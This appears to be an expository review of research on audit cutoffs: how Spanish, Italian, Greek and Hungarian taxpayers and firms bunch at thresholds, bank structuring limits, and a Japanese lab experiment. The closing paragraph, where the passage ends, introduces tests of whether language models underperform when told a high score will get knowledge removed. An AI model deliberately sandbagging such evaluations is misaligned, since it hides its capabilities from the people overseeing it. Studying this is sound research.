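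Firms that brought hidden sales into their accounts may also have declared the purchases behind them. A bar that had bought and sold coffee off the books would then report both the purchase and the sale, and the tax base would grow by its profit on the coffee. This explanation fits the model's account of the reform. Firms could instead have inflated their costs to declare more revenue without paying much more tax, but presumed revenue depended partly on costs, so a firm that invented purchases would often have raised its own cutoff.

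The third possibility is that the businesses really grew. If the sectors that joined early also recovered faster from Italy's recession, their revenue and costs would both have risen without any change in honesty. Di Gregorio and colleagues allowed for different trends between broad industries and between sectors with different growth before the reform, but this can't exclude a difference in growth that began later.

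The increase is so large that real growth, or a much wider change in reporting, is hard to rule out. Slightly more than half of the continuous filers already met all the conditions in 2010. If the others were of average size and accounted for the whole 12% rise, each would have had to report about 25% more revenue, and more still to make up for the firms that cut back. Most movements towards the cutoff were probably much smaller. The evidence that firms moved from both sides is therefore stronger than the evidence that the rule caused the 16.2% rise in profits, and the claim that the disclosed rule worked better than a secret one depends on that rise.

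### Greece: a target for the profit margin

In 2003, Greece began offering companies with revenue of up to €300,000 an exemption from audit if they reported a high enough profit as a share of revenue. The government published a target margin for each activity, such as 11% for making pharmaceuticals, 13% for ordinary hotels and 30% for courier services. A company with several activities had to meet the weighted average of the targets. *Clearing the bar* (Al-Karablieh, Koumanakos and Stantcheva, 2021) studied this "self-assessment" programme with the tax returns of about 100,000 companies from 1999 to 2016.

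The tax form made it easy to comply. A company worked out its taxable profit as usual and, if the margin was too low, wrote the missing amount in a special field. In return, the authorities would not audit the company for that year, although from 2006 they could select participants for a separate random check.

Participants' taxable margins clustered at the targets, most visibly at 13%, which applied to hotels, restaurants and several other common activities. The profits in their accounts looked much the same whether or not they took part that year. Nearly all the adjustment came from the special field, which suggests that companies changed their reports and not their real profitability.

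But a margin is a ratio, so a company can also raise it by reporting less revenue. For example, a restaurant taxed at 30% might normally report revenue of €200,000 and a taxable profit of €15,600, a margin of 7.8%.

| How the restaurant files | Reported revenue | Taxable profit | Margin | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the programme | €200,000 | €15,600 | 7.8% | €4,680 |
| Raises profit only | €200,000 | €26,000 | 13% | €7,800 |
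| Cuts revenue by 18% and raises profit | €164,000 | €21,320 | 13% | €6,396 |
| Cuts revenue by 40% only | €120,000 | €15,600 | 13% | €4,680 |

In the last row, the restaurant meets the target and avoids an audit without paying more tax on its profit, because it leaves €80,000 of costs out of its accounts along with the €80,000 of sales. It also had a reason to under-report costs under the programme, since participants paid extra value-added tax in proportion to the input costs they reported. At a 13% target, a restaurant that reported input costs of €100,000 paid this tax on a further €14,900 of presumed sales, compared with only about €3,000 if it reported €20,000.

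A company that reports no profit can't reach the target just by reporting less revenue, since zero is 0% of any revenue. But reporting less revenue does lower the profit it must declare. The restaurant would need to declare a profit of €26,000 on revenue of €200,000, but only €15,600 on revenue of €120,000.

### What Greek companies did to meet the target

Al-Karablieh and colleagues compared participants with companies that had revenue between €400,000 and €1 million, which made them too large to join. In their first year, participants reported on average about 18% less revenue than expected. The cut was largest, at 37%, among companies that took part only once, and their reported revenue was back to normal the next year. The first-year cut was 19% for companies that took part for two years in a row, 13% for those that stayed for three years, and about 6%, which is not clearly different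 from zero, for those that stayed for four.

Taxable profits moved the other way. One-time participants declared about €4,500 more, while companies that stayed for four years declared about €38,000 more in the first year alone. Much of that €38,000 brought in no tax, because many of these companies had been reporting losses. A company that goes from a loss of €30,000 to a profit of €8,000 has raised its taxable profit by €38,000 but pays tax on only €8,000.

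The 37% drop may overstate how much companies manipulated their revenue. When a company's sales actually collapse, the profit it must declare to meet the target also falls, so joining becomes cheaper. Some companies may therefore have joined because their revenue was low, which would produce a one-year dip followed by a full recovery. The comparison with larger companies can't separate this from manipulation, since similar trends in earlier years don't rule out a bad year that coincides with joining. Al-Karablieh and colleagues also note that they can't distinguish lower sales from false reports.

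The evidence of manipulation is firmer at the programme's size limit. In years when companies took part, their revenues clustered just below €300,000, but the same companies had shown no such cluster before the programme began. Companies slightly above the limit had evidently reduced their reported revenue to qualify, much like the Spanish companies that stayed below €6 million. The programme thus attracted companies to two cutoffs, one that rewarded them for reporting a higher margin and another that rewarded them for reporting less revenue.

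Participants owed more tax than they would have outside the programme, according to the study's estimates, but the extra tax was small. Over eleven years, 4,023 companies owed about €45 million while taking part, which was 7.4% of the corporate tax owed by small companies and 0.17% of the tax owed by all companies in the sample. The €45 million covers their whole tax bills, so the extra tax was only part of it.

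Some of the study's percentages look much larger. For example, tax owed by all eligible companies rose by about 60% on average in 2003. Participants accounted for only 12% of small companies' tax that year, so even if they would all otherwise have paid nothing, the programme could have raised the total by at most about 14%. The 60% is an average across companies, and those that went from paying nothing to paying something probably have a large effect on it.

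As in Italy, some honest companies may have declared profits they never made. A restaurant with a true margin of 8% might choose to pay tax on an extra 5% it never earned to avoid an audit for a year. Al-Karablieh and colleagues think it more likely that participants revealed some of the profit they had been hiding. Companies raised their declared profits easily, which supports this view but doesn't prove it.

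### Hungary: twice the minimum wage

Hungarian employers often declared the minimum wage for a worker and paid the rest in cash. This saved a lot of money, since taxes and social contributions took roughly half the cost of employing someone. From September 2006 to the end of 2010, the government therefore presumed that every private employee and self-employed person earned at least twice the minimum wage. An employer who paid less had to either pay contributions as if the wage were twice the minimum or file a form stating the true wage, which made an audit more likely.

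For employers who filed the form, then, twice the minimum wage was an audit cutoff, and the safe side was above it. Bíró, Prinz and Sándor (2021), in *The Minimum Wage, Informal Pay, and Tax Enforcement*, studied the cutoff's effects using records for a random half of the population from 2003 to 2011. They used the public sector as a comparison because a government is unlikely to help its own employees evade tax.

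| Group | Declared the minimum wage, 2005 | Declared the minimum wage, 2007 | Declared twice the minimum, 2005 | Declared twice the minimum, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private employees | 19.9% | 5.8% | 1.9% | 5.4% |
| Self-employed | 68.5% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 16.3% |
| Public employees | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

The rule explains only part of the fall at the minimum wage, since Hungary also introduced a higher minimum for skilled jobs in July 2006. The new cluster at exactly twice the minimum is clearer evidence of the rule's effect. The excess over a smooth distribution there was 5.5% of private employees and 17% of the self-employed in 2007, compared with almost none in 2005.

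The records follow the same people over time, so Bíró and colleagues could see where the cluster came from. Among people who declared the minimum wage in 2005, 10.5% of private employees and 19.2% of the self-employed declared exactly twice as much in 2007. Few workers receive a genuine raise of that size, and so many raises would be unlikely to end at the audit cutoff by chance. An honest employer would also have little reason to declare an extra minimum wage, since the tax on it would be due every month.

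The moves were most common where underreporting is easiest or most likely. The share was 13.8% in firms with up to five observed workers and 3.3% in those with more than 125. A reported minimum-wage salary was more likely to be false in occupations where most people have a university-level education, and the share there was 24.9%, compared with 4.6% where most have only primary schooling.

Bíró and colleagues estimate that the rule also caused about 2% of private employees on the minimum wage to leave formal employment. These workers were unusually likely to return later and unlikely to claim benefits, which suggests that many kept working without being declared. For every 1,000 private employees on the minimum wage, about 105 moved to twice the minimum and 20 left formal employment. If the rule caused all of these moves, it raised declared pay by 105 minimum wages and lowered it by 20, a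 net gain of 85.

The cluster shrank after 2007. The share of private employees at the cutoff rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to public employees in 2007, but by an average of only 2.3 points over 2007–2010. For the self-employed, the increases were 16 and 11.4 points. The researchers suggest that employers came to think an audit less likely than they had first feared. The recession that began in 2008 may also have reduced private pay, but their explanation fits the general point that people respond to the audit gap they perceive.

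In *The minimum wage, informal pay, and tax enforcement*, the journal version of the study, Bíró et al. (2022) conclude that taxing the minimum wage recovers some revenue from people who hide the rest of their pay, but also pushes some work off the books. An audit cutoff at twice the minimum wage has the same two effects because it raises the lowest pay a firm can report without triggering an audit.

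### Clusters that come with more revenue

In Spain, companies in the cluster had lowered their reported revenue, so a larger cluster meant a larger loss of tax. In Hungary, most people in the cluster were declaring more than before. The Greek companies at the target margins also paid more tax on average, even though many had cut their reported revenue. Bunching can therefore occur alongside better compliance, and an authority that removed a cutoff only because reports clustered there could lose revenue.

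The authority's gain depends on which part of the target a firm can change most easily. The Greek margin is profit divided by revenue, and the Italian test compared declared revenue with a figure calculated from declared inputs. The Hungarian cutoff was also a ratio, because it applied to pay per declared worker. An employer with two workers on the minimum wage could declare one of them at twice the minimum and stop declaring the other. Total declared pay would stay the same, and the remaining worker would be at the cutoff. Some of the workers who left formal employment may have been dropped in this way, although others probably lost their jobs or went unregistered for different reasons.

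Outside records make one part of a ratio harder to change. Greek companies that sold to the government couldn't report less revenue than the value of those sales, because the government had already withheld tax on them. Large fast-food restaurants also kept detailed sales records, which may help explain why hotels and restaurants cut their reported revenue by only about 12% when they joined the programme. Information and communication firms cut theirs by about 23%, and their taxable profits rose by much less.

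## Cutoffs where no clustering was found, and the case for secrecy

Economists have also looked for clustering at cutoffs in Denmark, Jamaica and Norway, and found none. Clustering can be absent for the same reasons it can be small, such as ignorance of the cutoff or indifference to audits, but the data may also contain too few reports to show a modest response.

### A bank's confidential limits

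Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities but can't examine every payment. Their software raises an alert when a transaction reaches a set amount, and a bank officer then dismisses the alert or passes it on. Banks keep these amounts secret because a money launderer who knew them could split a large sum into smaller transactions that wouldn't raise an alert, a practice known as smurfing or structuring.

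Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, looked for signs that criminals had learned two such limits at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. As in the tax studies, they fitted a polynomial to the distribution of transaction sizes away from the limit. They then added the excess just below the limit to the shortfall above it, expressed the total as a percentage of all transactions, and treated a total clearly above zero as evidence of splitting. The limits applied to two kinds of transaction, which the researchers call only A and B. The 2019 data contained about 50,000 type A transactions and 250,000 type B transactions.

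To learn how much splitting the method could detect, the researchers simulated both types and split some of the transactions above the limit. When they split 0.5% of all transactions, the method detected it at every setting. When they split 0.1%, the method missed it in type A and detected it in type B at two of three settings. In the real data, the method found no splitting at any setting. The table gives the results for one setting, with the lower confidence limit in brackets. The researchers replaced the real limits with realistic invented ones to protect them.

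| Data | Type A (%) | Type B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no splitting | −0.46 (−0.85) | −0.02 (−0.23) |
| Simulated, 0.1% split | −0.15 (−0.57) | 0.30 (0.10) |
| Simulated, 0.5% split | 1.05 (0.61) | 1.50 (1.29) |
| Real transactions, invented limit | −1.40 (−1.72) | 0.05 (−0.22) |
| Real transactions, real limit | −3.22 (−3.61) | −0.27 (−0.45) |

The simulations probably make the method look more sensitive than it was, because simulated transactions follow a smooth curve. The real type A result of −3.22% is too far below zero to be chance, and splitting would raise it, so the polynomial evidently fits those data badly near the limit. An error of that size could hide the 1.5 points that splitting 0.5% of transactions adds in the simulation. The type B result is more reliable. Splitting on that scale, about 1,250 transactions a year, is unlikely given this result, but 250 a year could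 have gone unnoticed. At the narrowest setting, the type B result was 0.12% with a lower bound of −0.01%, just short of what the researchers would have counted as evidence.

The bank dropped the type A limit in 2020 or 2021, which allowed a second test. If launderers had been staying below the limit and learned that it was gone, the distribution should have changed. Jensen and colleagues compared the last month before the change with the same month a year later and found no significant difference (p = 0.26). Comparing two-month periods gave almost the same result. Over longer periods the distributions differed, which the researchers attribute to Denmark's Covid lockdown.

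This second test adds little, however. If type A transactions were spread evenly over the year, each month had about 4,200. With that number, the test detects a change only if the share of transactions below some amount shifts by about 3 percentage points or more. Splitting 0.5% of transactions would shift that share by about half a point.

Even a perfect test could not show that the limits had stayed secret. Launderers who knew a limit might keep well below it or use another bank. They might also gain little by staying just under it, because Spar Nord has other rules that flag smaller transactions and does not flag everything above the limit.

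### The public $10,000 limit in the United States

A 1970 US law required banks to report large cash transactions. The Treasury set the public reporting threshold at $10,000 in 1972 and has never raised it. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Banks and other financial businesses filed roughly 167 million of these reports in fiscal years 2014–2023, each with details such as the customer's name, address and taxpayer number.

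Legislators wanted to follow drug money and make ordinary tax cheating harder, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). But people with money to hide could avoid the report by keeping each transaction small. Drug traffickers in Miami sent teams of couriers from branch to branch with small deposits, as the Lincoln Daily News recounts. Prosecutors struggled to convict such people under the 1970 law, which required the bank to report, and appeals courts disagreed about how far it applied to customers. In 1986, Congress therefore made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report.

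Whether the customer commits a crime depends on their purpose. According to the manual of the FFIEC, the council of US bank regulators, the crime covers cash transactions of any amount, at any number of banks and on any number of days. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 because that is what the shop took in breaks no law, but someone with $18,000 who splits it into two $9,000 deposits to avoid the report commits a crime, even if they earned the money honestly.

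In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the defendant admitted splitting cash to keep banks from reporting it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government also had to prove he knew this was illegal. Congress removed that requirement in September 1994, according to the Justice Department. Between 2009 and 2014, the department prosecuted 787 such cases against 1,126 defendants.

Banks must also report transactions that appear designed to avoid the $10,000 limit, so staying just below it can be risky. The report on an ordinary $12,000 deposit will probably go unread, since law enforcement agencies used the Treasury's search portal to open only about 5.4% of the reports filed in 2014–2023. But a series of deposits just under $10,000 can lead the bank to report the customer as suspicious.

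The legal history is much clearer than the number of deposits that cluster below $10,000. In *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash?*, Ruehsen and Murphy (2024) counted ten years of reports in which US businesses said they suspected splitting. Money service businesses, such as cheque cashers and money remitters, were on course to file about 600,000 of these reports in 2023. Monthly numbers shifted upwards in June 2020 for these businesses and in August 2020 for banks, although the banks' reports had begun to rise in April.

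Ruehsen and Murphy propose that criminals had been mixing illegal cash with the takings of restaurants and concert venues, and had to split it into small deposits when the pandemic closed those businesses. They acknowledge that banks may simply have searched harder. The closures also don't explain why banks' reports stayed high after restaurants reopened, unless criminals kept using their new methods.

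These are counts of suspected cases, and they include customers who only asked about the reporting rules. To measure bunching, a researcher would need the amounts of all cash deposits. Banks routinely report to the government only deposits that exceed $10,000 or look suspicious, so the federal data leave out the ordinary small deposits needed to estimate a counterfactual distribution.

### Jamaica's office for large taxpayers

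Jamaica opened a Large Taxpayer Office in April 2009, mainly for firms with annual gross receipts of at least J$500 million (US$5.7 million). Small (2017) examined returns for 2009–2012 from firms with receipts between J$100 million and J$1 billion in *The Effect of Taxpayer Service Provision on Tax Compliance for Large Taxpayers*. Neither a histogram nor a formal test for a jump in the density showed bunching at the J$500 million cutoff.

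Small's explanation is that a firm with receipts below the limit could still be placed in the office if it paid J$50 million in tax or was related to a firm already there, so staying below the limit might not keep it out. This may be true of subsidiaries, but it explains less about independent firms, since Small notes that those paying that much tax mostly have receipts above the limit anyway.

A more plausible reason is that the office's central aim was service. Each firm got a manager who gave tax advice, sent reminders and arranged certificates, which some firms may have welcomed. Income tax penalties were also weak, with a fine of only J$5,000 (US$57) for filing late.

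Yet the office did cost firms money. Economists who compared firms on both sides of the limit, before and after the office opened, found that it raised reported profit margins by 2–3 percentage points. On receipts of J$500 million, that is J$10–15 million of extra reported profit and, at the tax rate of one third, about US$38,000–57,000 of extra tax. The extra tax was a good reason to stay below the limit, but firms may not have expected it in the office's first years.

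The sample may also have been too small. It contained 2,432 income-tax returns over four years. If these were spread evenly, a cluster proportional to Spain's would add about 27 returns, and fewer if larger firms were scarcer, as they usually are. A response half as strong could easily have escaped notice. Small's sample of consumption-tax returns is larger, at 34,764, but firms file that tax monthly, so the same firms appear many times.

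### Norway's exemption from statutory audit

The Norwegian rule concerns a different kind of audit, the yearly check of a company's accounts by an auditor the company pays. Until 2011 every company had to have one. Norway then let companies opt out if they had no more than NOK 5 million in revenue (about €500,000), NOK 20 million in assets and ten employees, with a limited trial in 2011 and the full scheme from 2012. Lyngstadås and Mauritzen (2023), in *Adults in the room?*, found no other rule that used these limits, so this case appears to avoid the problem of several rules changing at once.

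Lyngstadås and Mauritzen compared histograms of revenue before and after the reform and saw no bunching below NOK 5 million, but they did not test for it formally. Their sample was 2,866 companies active throughout 2005–2015, which leaves out start-ups and companies that closed.

An audit is mandatory above the limit and optional below it, so the audit gap here could hardly be larger. But avoiding an audit saved a company only about NOK 14,000–20,000, or at most 0.4% of revenue at the limit. Judging from the paper's sample sizes, companies used the exemption in only about four of every ten years in which they were small enough. Some of the others were parent companies, which need an audit whatever their size, but many apparently preferred to keep their auditor.

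Revenue was also hard to misreport. A company's status depended on the previous year's figures, so a company above the limit had to report revenue below it in accounts that an auditor was still checking. Companies could still have delayed real sales, and those already exempt could have understated their growth. Lyngstadås and Mauritzen cite 2018 research by Bernard and co-authors that found companies managing their reported size to avoid audits or disclosure, so the Norwegian result may not apply elsewhere.

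An audit did matter to some owners. Companies near the limit that went without one paid out NOK 35,000–85,000 more in dividends a year. If owners wanted that money and an auditor would have prevented the payouts, the exemption gave them more than the saved audit fee, but apparently not enough to make many of them hold revenue down.

### Conditions for clustering

These cases suggest that a person or firm moves to the safe side of a cutoff when

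$$\Delta\hat p\cdot L>c(x),$$

where $\Delta\hat p$ is the audit gap they believe exists, $L$ is what they would lose from an audit, and $c(x)$ is the cost of moving the figure by the distance $x$. In Norway, $\Delta\hat p$ was as high as it can be but $L$ was small. In Jamaica, firms may have been unsure whether the office would cost them anything. If Spar Nord's limits stayed secret, launderers had no particular figure to stay below, and US companies that showed no response to a real audit gap before 2004 may not have known about it either.

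Two further conditions determine whether those who move form a visible cluster. First, the safe side of the cutoff has to offer real protection, which is doubtful where banks report customers who seem to be avoiding the limit. Second, moving further than necessary has to be a burden. Splitting a payment into many tiny ones takes a launderer more time and more helpers, so Jensen and colleagues expected payments just below the limit. They did not test that assumption. If small payments took no extra time or help, launderers who knew the limit would scatter their payments far below it, and a search for bunching would miss them.

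The cases can't show which condition matters most, because each differs from Spain and Italy in several ways at once.

### When hiding the rule works

If an authority keeps its audit cutoff secret, people can't deliberately stay just short of it, but the authority also can't tell them exactly what will trigger an audit. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) analysed this choice using the example of speed checks. Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and each mile of speeding is worth 10 to a driver.

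If the fine is 60 and the police hide, the expected fine is 6 per mile, so the driver speeds everywhere. If the police announce where they are, the driver slows down on the 10 miles they patrol. With a fine of 150, the expected fine when the police hide is 15 per mile, so the driver never speeds. Announcing the positions would then lead the driver to speed on the other 90 miles. Secrecy therefore works better only when the average risk is enough to deter speeding.

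Lazear applies the same reasoning to school tests. Pupils who find learning hard would give up if the test could cover the whole subject, so the school should announce exactly what it requires. Pupils who learn easily will study more of the subject if the requirements are vague.

*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) found a similar advantage in concentrating police checks. Suppose that half of 100 people will commit a crime unless they are certain to be caught, and that the police can check 50. If the police choose whom to check at random, all 50 still offend. If they openly check everyone in one district of 50 people, only the 25 offenders in the other district remain.

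Italy's gains from disclosure fit this reasoning, since few small firms there could expect an audit and a vague threat might not have deterred them. But audit cutoffs differ from speed checks. A driver who knows that the police are at mile 30 still has to pass them, whereas someone who knows an audit cutoff may be able to leave the watched range altogether. Italian firms did so by declaring more revenue, as the government wanted, but launderers do so by splitting payments, which defeats the purpose of the limit. Disclosure is therefore much easier to defend where the easiest way to escape an audit is to comply better.

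People who know a secret cutoff may also reveal it. Jensen and colleagues point to several cases in which bank employees helped criminals launder money, and such employees could pass on a limit. Even without a leak, taxpayers can infer a rule from who gets audited. If the chance of an audit is 20% above a secret cutoff and 5% below it, an adviser with 100 clients on each side will see about 20 audits among the larger clients and 5 among the smaller ones. That is enough to suspect a rule based on size, although locating the cutoff to within a few percent would take many more clients or several years. Clients who know the cutoff only roughly will leave a margin below it, which spreads out the cluster and makes it harder to detect.

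An authority can limit the damage by changing a secret cutoff before people learn it, or by combining it with a public one. US banks generally set their own confidential limits below the public $10,000 cutoff, so a customer who stays under $10,000 may still trigger an alert.

Secrecy also makes outside checks harder. To protect Spar Nord's limits, Jensen and colleagues published neither the transaction data nor graphs of them, so other researchers cannot find out why the polynomial fit the type A data so badly. A bank that never tests for clustering may keep relying on a limit that has leaked, and people with the most to hide are the most likely to have sought it out.

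## Laboratory and field experiments with announced audit rules

Tax records show what people reported but rarely what they earned, so researchers usually have to infer evasion from patterns in the reports. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher assigns each participant an income and can compare it with what the participant reports. The researcher also sets and announces the chance of an audit, which largely rules out ignorance of the cutoff as an explanation for participants' behavior.

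In the standard design, each participant sees a private income on a screen, decides how much of it to report and pays tax on that amount. A computer then applies the announced audit rule, and anyone found to have hidden income pays a penalty. After many rounds, participants receive real money that depends on how much they kept.

Experimenters have mostly used random audits. In an early exception, *Tax compliance with endogenous audit selection rules* (1993), Alm, Cronshaw and McKee tested audits that depend on the report, including a cutoff rule. Kamijo and colleagues object that the rules in that comparison did not use the same amount of auditing. One rule may therefore produce more honest reports than another only because it involves more audits.

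### Four audit rules in a Japanese laboratory

To make a fairer comparison, Kamijo and colleagues recruited 140 students at Kochi University of Technology in 2014 and 2015. Each student played 20 rounds under a single rule, in groups of four that changed every round. Incomes were random multiples of 10 yen up to 1,000, and the 20% tax and triple penalty described earlier applied.

| Rule | Students | Whom the computer audited |
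|---|---|---|
| Random | 24 | One of the four group members, whatever they reported |
| Cutoff at 750 | 36 | A third of those who reported less than 750 |
| Cutoff at 500 | 40 | Half of those who reported less than 500 |
| Lowest report | 40 | Whoever reported least in the group |

If everyone behaved as predicted, each rule would trigger audits of one report in four. The cutoff rules trigger more audits if more people than predicted report low incomes, so the comparison is only approximately fair.

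Under both cutoffs, the theory predicts that students with incomes up to the cutoff will report honestly and those with higher incomes will report exactly the cutoff. The 750 cutoff is the revenue-maximising rule for this setting, but students with incomes below it do equally well by hiding income or telling the truth. Under the 500 cutoff, students below it do better by telling the truth, because hiding 100 yen saves 20 yen in tax but costs 30 yen in expected penalties. Under random audits, the expected penalty for hiding 100 yen is only 15 yen, so students should report zero income.

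The table compares the average share of true income that students reported, as given by Kamijo and colleagues, with the shares implied by the prediction.

| True income (yen) | Cutoff at 750: predicted | Cutoff at 750: actual | Cutoff at 500: predicted | Cutoff at 500: actual | Lowest report: actual | Random: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–250 | 100% | 53% | 100% | 62% | 81% | 48% |
| 260–500 | 100% | 56% | 100% | 74% | 70% | 49% |
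| 510–750 | 100% | 63% | 80% | 69% | 62% | 57% |
| 760–1,000 | 86% | 64% | 57% | 52% | 55% | 48% |
| All | 96% | 59% | 84% | 64% | 66% | 51% |

Students reported much less than predicted under both cutoffs and much more than predicted under random audits. The prediction was closest for the highest earners under the 500 cutoff, who reported 52% of their income instead of the predicted 57%.

### How many people went to the cutoff

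Students facing the 750 cutoff told the truth in 37.2% of reports when their income was 750 or less. Under the 500 cutoff, where hiding income lost money on average, students told the truth in 51.9% of reports on incomes up to 500. The stronger incentive probably helped, but almost half of these reports were still false.

For incomes above 750, the experiment should have produced a large cluster of reports at exactly 750. Kamijo and colleagues don't give the share of reports at that figure, but their averages allow a rough estimate of its upper limit. Under this rule, 31.7% of all reports were truthful, compared with 37.2% for incomes up to 750, which implies that students with higher incomes reported them in full about 15% of the time. This group reported 64% of its income on average, so at most about 57% of its reports could have been at 750, even if every other untruthful report was zero.

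Some high earners took a large and unprofitable risk. Kamijo and colleagues found that when the cutoff was 750 yen, a student hid more than 750 and escaped an audit in 3.82% of all reports. Only students who earned more than 750 could do this, and the computer would have caught a third of those who tried, so roughly 23% of the reports from these high earners must have hidden more than 750. A student with an income of 1,000 could report 750 and keep 850 for certain. Reporting zero gave a two-thirds chance of keeping 1,000 and a one-third chance of keeping 400, an average of 800.

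Under the 500 cutoff, the same calculation gives about 8%. Reporting zero on an income of 1,000 cost 200 yen on average there, compared with the best report, instead of 50. Students seem to have avoided mistakes more often when they cost more, although the 8% comes from only about eight unaudited reports.

Reports responded only weakly to the cutoff. Kamijo and colleagues fitted one line relating reported income to actual income for incomes below 750, and another for higher incomes. Each extra 100 yen of income raised the report by 64 yen in the lower range and 21 yen in the higher range, whereas the theory predicts 100 and 0. The evidence for a break at 750 was suggestive (p = 0.076).

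The 750 cutoff brought in 94.1 yen of revenue per report, very close to the predicted 93.4. This is poor evidence for the theory, because the audit chance and the penalty made anyone who reported less than 750 pay the full tax on average. Expected revenue therefore had to lie between about 93 and 100 yen, whatever students reported. Penalties supplied 32.7 yen per report, whereas the theory predicts none.

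### Auditing whoever reports least

Under the lowest-report rule, students had no fixed figure to aim for, because the risk depended on what three other people reported. If the others are honest, someone who reports $r$ has the lowest report with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{r}{1000}\right)^3 .$$

The audit probability is 51% for a report of 200 and falls to one third at about 307, where hiding income becomes profitable. The theory therefore predicts honest reporting below 307 and growing concealment above it.

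Students broadly followed this pattern, reporting 81% of the lowest incomes and 55% of the highest. For incomes above 330, only about 8% of reports were truthful under the lowest-report rule, compared with about 28% under the 750 cutoff. Average compliance was still higher under the lowest-report rule, because many students hid part of their income and few hid nearly all of it. Under the cutoff, many students reported either nearly all of their income or almost none.

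The lowest-report rule should have performed worse than the 750 cutoff, but students reported 66% of their income under it and 59% under the cutoff. The evidence for this reversal is weak. Kamijo and colleagues estimated the difference at 8.5 percentage points (p = 0.012) after controlling for students' characteristics. Their later analysis, which left out more students with incomplete questionnaires, found a difference of 8.7 points, but with p = 0.095.

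The 750 cutoff may not have done better than random audits. Some of the statistical tests treated a student's 20 reports as 20 independent observations, which overstates the strength of the evidence. When Kamijo and colleagues used one average per student, the lowest-report rule clearly beat random audits (p = 0.006), but the cutoff did not.

The same researchers also ran sessions without an announced rule, in which a student chose whom to audit after seeing the reports. In theory, reporters should expect the equivalent of random audits and report nothing. They reported 58% of their income when the auditor could check one person, and 63% when the auditor could also pay 600 yen for each further check. The extra checks were almost never worth buying, and auditors bought them in 7 of 160 games.

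Compliance was about as high without a rule as under the announced cutoff. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate their risk of being audited when they can't predict the auditor's choice. If so, disclosing the rule could weaken deterrence somewhat, although the small differences between these groups don't establish that.

### Dislike of risk does not explain the results

Under the 750 cutoff, even a slight dislike of risk should make people with incomes below 750 tell the truth, since hiding income adds risk and gains them nothing on average. Yet most of their reports were false. Risk aversion also can't explain why high earners turned down a guaranteed 850 yen for a gamble worth 800 yen on average.

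Students' attitudes to risk don't explain much about who told the truth either. After the game, the students chose between lotteries and guaranteed sums of money. Kamijo and colleagues first found that students who disliked risk told the truth less often, but in a later version they reported the opposite. Their 2017 analysis, which also accounted for the audit rule and other characteristics, found no effect.

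### Honesty without a threat

Honesty is a better explanation for behaviour under random audits. Students could gain on average by hiding everything, yet 22% of their reports were truthful. The high earners who unnecessarily reported more than 750 also gave up money. Kamijo and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Baldry in which people avoided risk more often when the task was described as paying tax than when they faced an equivalent gamble. Some people are evidently reluctant to evade tax on moral grounds.

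A German field experiment shows that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance*, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016) worked with the Evangelical Lutheran Church in Bavaria to study a local church tax that had historically relied on no deterrence. They gave some people a reason to fear enforcement and offered others rewards. Official records showed what people owed and what they paid, so the researchers could observe evasion directly, as in a laboratory.

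If people cared only about money, nobody would have paid a tax that the church didn't enforce. Dwenger and colleagues found that substantial compliance came from people's own motivation. In a 2014 draft, they noted that the system could contain donors as well as evaders, because the church also encouraged members to pay more than they owed. A payment well above the minimum needed to avoid scrutiny may therefore have nothing to do with audits.

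Kamijo and colleagues count this study among the earlier empirical tests of a cutoff rule. But the finding about people's own motivation concerns payments made without any threat, so it can't show how closely people would aim for a cutoff.

Honesty alone cannot explain the Japanese results either. Kamijo and colleagues point out that if a fixed share of students always told the truth, reports would be higher than predicted under every rule, but they were lower under the cutoffs. A tendency to obey the experimenters fails as an explanation for the same reason.

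### Misjudged odds and careless choices

Students may have misjudged the odds of an audit, even though the instructions stated them. They reported a smaller share of their income after paying a larger penalty in the previous round. Some may have believed that a recent audit made another less likely, although each round was independent.

A simpler explanation, however, is that the people who hide the most income receive the largest penalties and may keep hiding income in the next round out of habit. A 2010 experiment by Coricelli and co-authors, which Kamijo and colleagues cite, found that people evaded less after an audit. The effect of past audits is therefore uncertain.

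For misjudgement to explain both results, students would also have to overestimate the one-in-four risk under random audits and underestimate the one-in-two risk below the 500 cutoff. Carelessness fits both results more easily, because a careless student can only report too much when the best report is zero and too little when it is the full income. No single explanation covers all the students, and a mixture of honest, careless and risk-seeking people seems most likely.

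The payments gave students little reason to be careful. Students received 800 yen for attending plus their earnings from three of the 20 rounds, drawn at random, for an average total of about $19. A student with an income of 1,000 who reported zero instead of 750 would lose 50 yen on average if that round counted. Each round had a 15% chance of counting, so the expected loss was 7.5 yen, or about 7 US cents. A firm deciding whether to stay below a real cutoff may have thousands of dollars at stake and an accountant to do the calculation.

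### What the laboratory leaves out

The students knew the rule far better than most taxpayers do. An experimenter read the instructions aloud, the students answered a quiz, and the experimenter announced the answers. They could also change a report by typing a different number, without having to hide invoices or alter accounts. Yet probably at least four in ten reports from the students who should have chosen 750 gave a different amount. Similarly, some of the Spanish companies that remained just above their cutoff may have known about it and been able to move below it.

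A typing error in the quiz could have blurred the cluster. The instructions said that anyone who reported 750 or more would not be audited, but the quiz put reports of exactly 750 in the audited group. A student who relied on the quiz would have reported 760 to avoid an audit.

Only 36 students, all from one university, faced the 750 cutoff. Each played 20 rounds, which produced many reports but little information about how other people would behave. Business owners may be better at judging audit risks and may have stronger habits of evasion or honesty than students who are given an imaginary income.

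Audits in the experiment also cost honest students nothing, so they had no reason to avoid one. Some honest Greek and Italian businesses may have reported more than they had earned to escape an audit, but the students could not do this.

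## Tests of language models that are told of a score limit

The students in Kochi knew their cutoff and could report any figure they liked. Researchers have put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a similar position. Before a test, they tell the model that its developers will remove its knowledge of a subject if it answers more than half of the questions on that subject correctly. They then compare its score with its score when there is no such penalty.

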